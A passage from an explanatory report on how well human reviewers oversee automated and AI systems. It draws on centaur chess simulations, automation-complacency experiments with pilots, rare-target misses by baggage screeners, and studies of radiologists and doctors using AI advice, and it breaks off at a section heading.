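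Edwards dismisses as fantasy the idea that someone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw against top correspondence players, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. That would be a fair test, particularly if the opponents did not know which entrant was following the engine. It would be better if the games also began from unbalanced positions. The Top Chess Engine Championship already does this because engines draw too often from the normal starting position, according to The Spectator. Approving a long run of easy cases similarly shows very little about a reviewer, so reviewers should be tested on hard cases.

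### Choosing between a person's move and an engine's

A simulation allows the controlled comparison that tournaments lack. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) built a centaur from two chess programs. Maia learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur rated 1900, while Leela learned only by playing itself. In the simulation, both pick their moves directly from the current position, without looking ahead. If they pick different moves, a third program, the manager, chooses which one the team plays.

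The team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, taking each side of 500 opening positions. Its score was the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a point. Shoresh and Loewenstein first used a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia and compared three kinds of manager.

The expert manager is a stronger version of Stockfish that scores both suggested moves and picks the better one. The trained manager learned by trial and error from game results. It receives the position but not the two suggestions, so it has to learn which player's move to choose in which kinds of position. The approximate oracle plays each suggestion out to the end of the game, using the opponent's actual replies, and chooses the one with the better result. Nobody could use it in a real game, but it gives an idea of how much a perfect choice could gain.

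| Who plays or chooses | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

Each of the three managers made the team better than either player alone. This complementarity required no discussion or explanation between the players. Choosing between the players at random gave a score between their individual scores, so having two different players was not enough to improve the team.

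Surprisingly, the expert never scored above 0.501 as a manager, though at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert evaluates each move as if it would also play all the moves that follow, so it may choose a strong move that needs an exact follow-up neither Maia nor Leela finds. The trained manager learned from games that Maia and Leela finished, so its choices took their weaknesses into account. A senior reviewer could make the same mistake as the expert by approving a plan that would work only if the reviewer carried it out.

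The oracle's score of 0.799 should be read more cautiously, because the oracle has access to this particular opponent's replies and can pick a poor move that the opponent happens to mishandle. The score also does not measure the value of human-like judgement in particular, since Leela's partner was always Maia. An oracle choosing between two engines that are not human-like might gain a lot too.

### Why the gain vanished as the engine improved

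Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela's network with three successively stronger ones. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points. With the first network, both practical managers still beat Leela alone, although the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two strongest, neither manager improved on Leela, but the oracle still did by a considerable margin.

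So the weaker player's move was sometimes the better choice, but the practical managers could not tell when. The oracle rarely chose that player's move, which suggests that the benefit came from a small number of important decisions. A trained manager would therefore have few examples to learn from. Shoresh and Loewenstein caution that the oracle may be biased towards the stronger player, because it uses that player to finish its simulated games.

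The break-even rule becomes harder for reviewers to meet as Maia's move is less often the better one. Suppose Maia's move is better in half of all disagreements, and a manager recognises half of those cases. The manager at least breaks even if it wrongly switches to Maia in no more than half of the others. If Maia's move is better in only 1% of disagreements, the limit for wrong switches falls to about 0.5%. Even that limit assumes that a wrong switch loses no more than a right one gains, which becomes less likely as Leela's advantage grows.

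A simple rule for when to trust the weaker player did not work either. Shoresh and Loewenstein described positions using features that chess players understand, such as the number of pieces, the available attacks and the king's freedom to move. A manager that added these up with fixed weights chose the same player every time. A deep neural network using the same features improved on Maia, scoring 0.47 in the evenly matched team, but its choices are hard to interpret. If other fields are similar, an instruction such as "overrule the system in unusual cases" will miss most of what a reviewer could contribute.

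### What this means for a weaker reviewer

A reviewer who is worse than the system on average therefore has to recognise the few cases where the system is wrong. The simulation suggests this may be possible, because the trained manager learned from results where to trust each player without being a chess expert. It did need some knowledge of the game. Its internal workings showed that it had learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that people working with stronger machines should still learn the subject.

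The practical managers' failure with the strongest networks does not prove that a person would fail, because the simulation included no real people and its manager could only pick one of two moves. Edwards could spend days on a position, explore an idea that no program had suggested and have an engine test it. Edwards's experience in the 32nd final is not encouraging, but chess is probably a draw with good play, so there may have been nothing left for him to find.

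Most work that people review also lacks the fixed goal and clear results of chess. The trained manager could learn because the researchers played out both suggested moves from the same position and compared the results. A benefits office cannot decide the same application twice and compare what happens to the applicant. It may also have to balance speed, fairness and cost without an agreed way to score its decisions.

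## Pilots, laboratory operators and baggage screeners watching for rare failures

Power stations, factories and airlines had people watching reliable machines decades before anyone reviewed the output of an AI system. Psychologists who studied these jobs could show the same failure to many people and count how many noticed, which a benefits office can't do.

### What automation leaves people to do

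Bainbridge (1983) described the main difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, she argued, and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. That usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who ticks boxes for every AI output could likewise do so without noticing what the output says.

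Taking over from automation is difficult because operators who have only watched for some time may have lost their skill through lack of practice. Failures also tend to need unusual actions, which take more skill than normal running. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at once can't prepare this way. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

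Bainbridge's point about checking a computer's decisions, which she called "an impossible task", applies most directly to review. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't verify each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, the person has a poor basis for that judgement too.

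That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could not have written a program may still run it and see that its total is wrong. Her argument applies best where the reviewer has the same information as the machine and no quicker way to test the result.

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies, so later tests matter. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports research by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner showing that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Casner and his colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly survived, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's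 position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both manual and thinking skills to fade. Reviewers of AI output, including the doctors whose loss of skill researchers have since measured, depend almost entirely on thinking skills, which faded more in Casner's pilots.

### Watching gauges while flying by hand

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people monitor a machine less well when its reliability never changes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the set-up in an earlier report on the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults ran a simple flight simulation with three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the fuel at the right level. Automation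 handled the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any pointer that drifted out of place.

Sixteen pointers drifted in each ten-minute block, and the automation missed some of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key before the fault cleared itself. For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or nine of the 16. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and nine.

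From the second block onwards, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give the averages as 82% and 33%. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

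The experiment detected no difference in alertness between people whose automation consistently missed two faults per block and people whose automation consistently missed seven. More frequent failures were therefore not enough to keep people alert, though with only six people at each level, the experiment could have overlooked a moderate effect.

People also caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They missed more when other work competed for their attention. This suggests that a reviewer with nothing else to do may perform much better than one who reviews between other duties. Each session lasted only 30 minutes, so the result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

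Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the experiment in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen, to test whether people had missed faults only because the gauges were off to one side. The result was the same, although only 12 people took part.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. A person with several tasks attends to those that seem to need it. When the automation works, skipping a check has no bad consequence, so the person learns that skipping checks is safe. Attention can also lapse while someone is looking at the relevant information, so a record of what a reviewer opened does not prove they took it in. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

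### Missed events and false prompts

The gauge experiment measured only failures to notice, but an automated aid can also give wrong instructions. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested both kinds of error with 80 students in another simulated flying task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that their other instruments were always accurate.

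| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events (35% elsewhere in the report), while students working alone missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one followed none of them.

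Participants knew the aid could miss events. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong prompts.

The aid still helped overall, raising the score by five points. But if the aid had carried out its own instructions, it would have been right 88 times in 100. Students supervising it were right 88.67 times, so they added less than one correct response. They corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, a catch rate of 47%, but responded wrongly to about five of its 88 correct prompts, a false override rate of 5.6%. Many of those wrong responses were probably slips, not disagreements with the aid. If the aid had made only five errors in 100 and the students' two rates had stayed the same, their supervision would have lowered the score by about three points.

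Professional pilots follow false prompts too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators of a fire. Some later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A reviewer can therefore give an honest but wrong account of why they approved something.

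Shutting down the engine may be reasonable, because if the other engines are running, an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than leaving a real fire burning. The pilots' false memories are therefore better evidence of a bias than the shutdowns.

### Colleagues, warnings and accountability

Skitka ran a second experiment to see what would reduce these errors. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts. Pairs did no better than individuals.

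If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that, possibly because each person relied on the other, or because both relied on the same aid. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so checking was not their only task. A second reviewer who works separately and doesn't know what the first decided might catch more.

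Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference, and telling students during training that they must verify every prompt did not help significantly. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version. A trained person can check a false prompt but has no signal for when to look for an unannounced event.

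The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people. Students have responded better. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers held them accountable. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. The same could be true of a doctor or a judge whose name is on the decision.

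### When checking rarely is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments can't look at all of them continuously and should look less often at those that rarely need attention. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people ought to check and then show that they check less often than that.

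The gauge experiment is open to this objection. Faults disappeared after ten seconds, so someone checking the gauges at reasonable intervals could miss many. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the other two tasks, so some neglect of the gauges followed from the instructions.

But the group with variable automation had the same instructions and caught far more faults, with no significant loss on the other tasks. People in the constant group could apparently have monitored much better while doing little worse on those tasks. They may have had no way of knowing this, but it is hard to argue that their level of checking was the best available.

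The objection is stronger in ordinary work, where checking takes time. If a three-minute check catches half of all errors, and each error takes four hours to repair, checking saves time only when more than 2.5% of the machine's outputs are wrong. Counting false overrides would raise that threshold.

A reviewer may therefore be right to stop checking a good system, at least if the reviewer's employer bears the consequences of mistakes. If a patient or a welfare claimant bears them, the reviewer will see them as much less serious than they are. Whether it is rational to check less affects who is to blame for the errors that get through, but a reviewer who checks one output in ten can still catch at most a tenth of all errors.

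### Better routine results and worse recoveries

Automation may only gather information, or it may also analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and co-authors, 2013) pooled 18 experiments on the effects of increasing the degree of automation. More automation improved performance and tended to reduce workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse and knew less about what was going on.

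The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. If so, a reviewer is in a better position when an AI system summarises a claimant's file than when it recommends refusing the claim.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. More automation is worthwhile on average if the gain when the system works, multiplied by how often it works, exceeds the extra loss when it fails, multiplied by how often it fails. If the extra loss from a failure is 50 times the gain from a routine success, the break-even failure rate is about 2%. A highly reliable system can therefore be worth having even though it makes people worse at stepping in when it fails, but the organisation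 should not then rely on them to do so.

The pooled result indicates the direction of the effect more than its size. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the method ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, using statistical significance to separate the performance ranks, and then correlated the two rankings. A large difference could therefore count the same as a small one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this method supports the conclusions.

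Researchers also question whether results from simplified tasks carry over to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had too little statistical power and problems with its measurements, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own reports. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

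Experts in a realistic control room have training and procedures that students lack, so the harm may well be smaller for them. But expert operators are scarce, so studies of them are often small and can easily miss a real effect. The trade-off is well supported in simplified tasks, but it remains unsettled for skilled crews. Many AI reviewers probably work in conditions closer to the simplified tasks, with little practice in handling failures and nobody else in the room.

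### Systems that get worse without warning

The gauge experiment ended with a total failure, which people partly noticed. AI systems can also deteriorate gradually, for instance when an update makes a model worse at one kind of case. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation. Operators get no warning of the change and have to infer it from a few scattered errors, some of which would have happened anyway.

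Suppose a system's error rate triples from 1% to 3% and a reviewer catches half of its errors. In 200 outputs, the reviewer would expect to find one error before the change and three after it. By chance, the reviewer would have an 8% probability of finding three or more before the change, and a 20% probability of finding at most one after it. Even an attentive reviewer could go through several hundred outputs before having good reason to suspect a change. An organisation that combines the findings of all its reviewers could detect it much sooner.

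Earlier reliance on the system makes this worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct answers later turned out wrong, people were less able to spot even obvious errors. This extends the older results on monitoring gauges to AI advice, and it suggests that a review process can appear to work while the AI performs well.

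Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have a similar job. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of these drivers because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others had found that supervising it took about as much mental work as driving. Both can be true, because supervision may be tiring and still leave people looking elsewhere.

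### Why people miss rare targets

Baggage screeners look for threats directly, and almost every bag is harmless. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects and changed only how often a tool was present.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
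| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers gave up sooner when targets were rare. Anyone searching an image has to decide when to stop, and people learn to stop sooner when nearly every "nothing here" answer is correct.

People also want more evidence before they raise an alarm when targets are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons could tell weapons from harmless objects about as well when weapons were rare as when they were more common. But the volunteers were less willing to report a weapon when weapons were rare, so they missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

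This shift can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose bags with threats look more suspicious than harmless ones by 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the screener stops every bag above some level of suspicion. If half of all bags contain a threat, the best level is midway between the two averages, and the screener misses about 11% of threats. If only 1% do, these are the results for 10,000 bags:

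| Screener's rule | Threats missed, of 100 | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the midway level | 11 | 1,046 | 1,057 |
| Minimise total errors | 72 | 10 | 82 |

A screener who treats all mistakes as equally bad should let 72% of the threats through. Keeping the threshold at the midway level makes sense only if a missed threat is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Organisations that want reviewers to catch rare errors therefore have to tell them how many false alarms are acceptable. Managers who complain about every false alarm are in effect encouraging reviewers to miss more errors.

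People miss some rare targets because they press "no" out of habit and notice the mistake a moment too late. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), most of the rarity effect went away. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe allowed corrections in a harder search through luggage images in 2009, volunteers still missed many rare targets. An undo button is an easy improvement to a review screen, but it won't help a reviewer who never saw the problem.

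Training does not remove the effect either. Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport screeners in 2013, and they too missed more targets when targets were rare. The most promising remedy in the 2007 experiments was a short burst of practice in which targets were common and volunteers got immediate feedback. Afterwards, they remained more willing to report a target when targets were rare again and they got no feedback.

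### Planting threats in real luggage

Airports use a version of this remedy. In threat image projection, software inserts a library picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious; otherwise, it reports the miss. These are seeded errors like those in the programming experiment, except that the screener encounters them during real work.

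Airports use planted threats to measure their catch rate because real bombs are too rare. Measuring one screener's rate takes many planted images. A screener who catches 80 of 100 could easily have a true rate from about 71% to 87%, and an airport would need nearly 300 images per screener to reliably distinguish one who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. For a small team reviewing AI output, it makes more sense to measure the process as a whole than to rank the reviewers.

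Seeding can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and about ten remain. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, the 40 they found came from a total of 100, and 60 remain.

Planting fictitious threats also changes how screeners work. If one bag in 50 contains one, screeners are no longer looking for something that almost never appears, so they will probably search longer and flag more bags. That makes them more likely to catch real threats, but also to delay harmless bags. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. If an organisation tests its reviewers for a month and then stops, they will probably do worse afterwards than their scores suggest.

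Scores mislead most when planted threats differ from real ones. Screeners may come to recognise pictures from the library, or notice that an inserted object doesn't quite fit the bag around it. They can also become good at spotting the kinds of threat in the library and stay poor at spotting others. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Adam Biggs examined millions of searches from the phone game *Airport Scanner*. Illegal items were common in the game overall, but players still did very badly on the particular items that hardly ever appeared. Planting many ordinary factual mistakes in AI output may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a kind of error nobody has planted.

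Projected images also test only whether the screener notices something on the screen. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scans and pat-downs, so the result isn't comparable with a score on X-ray images. A realistic test of AI review would likewise check whether anyone acts when a reviewer objects to a planted error.

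Planting mistakes in an AI system's output makes the AI look less reliable than it is. Baggage screening does not have this problem, because a fictitious gun is not evidence that the X-ray machine is faulty. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

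Telling reviewers straight after each case that the error was planted should limit the damage, especially if they also see the system's real error rate. Whoever runs the test should count false overrides as well as the errors reviewers catch.

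## Doctors reading scans and diagnosing with AI

Like baggage screeners, radiologists who read screening mammograms look for something rare, since fewer than one in a hundred of the women they see has cancer. A Swedish trial tested their work with AI on a much larger scale than most human review gets. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

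### The Swedish mammography trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the AI and the radiologists divided the work. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they read the scan before turning on the marks. The radiologists always made the decision to recall, but their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% of women for further tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

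The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that a scan is high-risk should be more willing to recall the woman, and one who knows that it is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms. Sorting also made cancer much less rare among the high-risk scans. Radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10, but in only one of about 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

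*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts of cancers, false alarms and readings.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
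|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, the same reduction as in the interim results, and found more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. Routine screening in Germany also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 screens compared with 5.7 without it, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

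The evidence on cancers diagnosed between screenings is weaker. They were 12% less common with AI support, and ecancer, a cancer news site, reported this as a reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so there may have been no reduction. The trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but the trial has not shown how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

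### What did the radiologists add?

The trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists. The AI did not decide alone in any group, so the results don't isolate what the human check added.

In the interim results, the AI flagged 490 scans as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women scanned, 136 of whom had cancer, and declined to recall the other 301. Recalling those 301 would have raised false alarms in the AI group from 617 to as many as 918. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall them depends on how many of the 301 had a cancer that showed up later.

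At the other end of the scale, radiologists read 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers. An AI that cleared these scans by itself would have missed all six, but the radiologists might have found more cancers by spending that time elsewhere.

Other studies come closer to testing AI alone. In Swedish research led by Karin Dembrower, AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. That suggests a radiologist's first reading adds little. However, people were still involved, because two radiologists discussed the scans that the AI flagged.

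*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with human readers on about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled more women (6.5% versus 5.5%). The AI was also more sensitive than the readers' final joint decision.

If an AI finds more cancers than people do, a person with the power to overrule it can dismiss some of the cancers it finds. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on radiologists who read scans after an AI had read them. In 1,760 readings, they made 13 false overrides, dismissing cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. In another 32 cases, both the first and the second reader missed the cancer. The false overrides have to be weighed against the false alarms that the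 same radiologists prevented.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments with planted errors show more directly what doctors catch. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

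| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, with 30% of suggestions wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists improved on the supposed AI, by about one point. They would have lowered the accuracy of a system that erred less than 28% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and disagreed with about 20% of the correct suggestions, as expected of reviewers who could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

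The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Real systems are wrong much less than 30% of the time, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had several categories to choose from, so they could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong rating. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

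Readers can miss more cancers when they use an AI that fails to mark them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. In the 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. But in 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it.

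Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cases with missed cancers when using AI, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a drop of 32 points. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors.

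AI support can lead radiologists to miss some cancers even when researchers don't deliberately select cases the AI got wrong. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed them before deciding. They found 284 cancers with AI support, compared with 307 without it, but wrongly recalled only 53 healthy women instead of 124. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found unaided and found 16 they had missed. The researchers had set the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, and this may have made the readers too reluctant to recall women.

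Chatbots give doctors a whole diagnosis rather than a mark on an image. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got sound suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

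Physicians who received sound suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, according to the newsletter AI-Rx, and those who received some flawed ones scored 14 points lower. If the flawed suggestions lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but their training was not enough to protect them from its errors.

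But the trial does not show that such training is useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points are the difference between good and bad advice, not the harm of giving doctors a chatbot. Bad advice from a colleague may be just as harmful. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

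### When doctors discount good advice

A doctor can also make a good AI's answers worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those with only conventional resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The mammography trial did not compare doctors using AI with AI alone.

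It is less clear that the doctors rejected correct answers. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never seen the answers it gave the researchers. Written cases also favour the AI, because the doctor has no patient to examine and so no information to add. A later randomised trial found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

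Radiology provides better evidence of discounting. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. Background information about the patient did help. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

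Doctors might give new evidence too little weight, whatever its source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors estimated the probability that invented patients had a urinary tract infection, saw one more piece of evidence, and estimated again. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers described the two as equally accurate, with a positive result in 80% of infected patients and a negative one in 60% of uninfected patients.

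Doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI than when it came from the dipstick. About a third practically ignored the AI result, compared with 7% for the dipstick. A positive result should double the odds of infection, and a negative one should cut them to a third. For a doctor who starts at a 50% chance of infection, the researchers' estimates of how strongly doctors responded imply the following.

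| Estimated chance of infection | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors with the AI | 65% | 35% |

Doctors mostly discounted the AI when its result was reassuring. After a negative result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI rather than an established test. This may be rational, because doctors have good reason to doubt the stated accuracy of an unfamiliar tool more than that of a test used for years. The tool was also hypothetical, and doctors might learn to trust a real one.

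The doctors also made a mistake that distrust does not explain. In a later part of the experiment, they saw results from both the AI and the dipstick. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing. They changed their estimates about as much as doctors who knew that the two results were independent. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they check an AI's recommendation against a fact the AI had already used and think they have confirmed it.

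### Finding less without the AI

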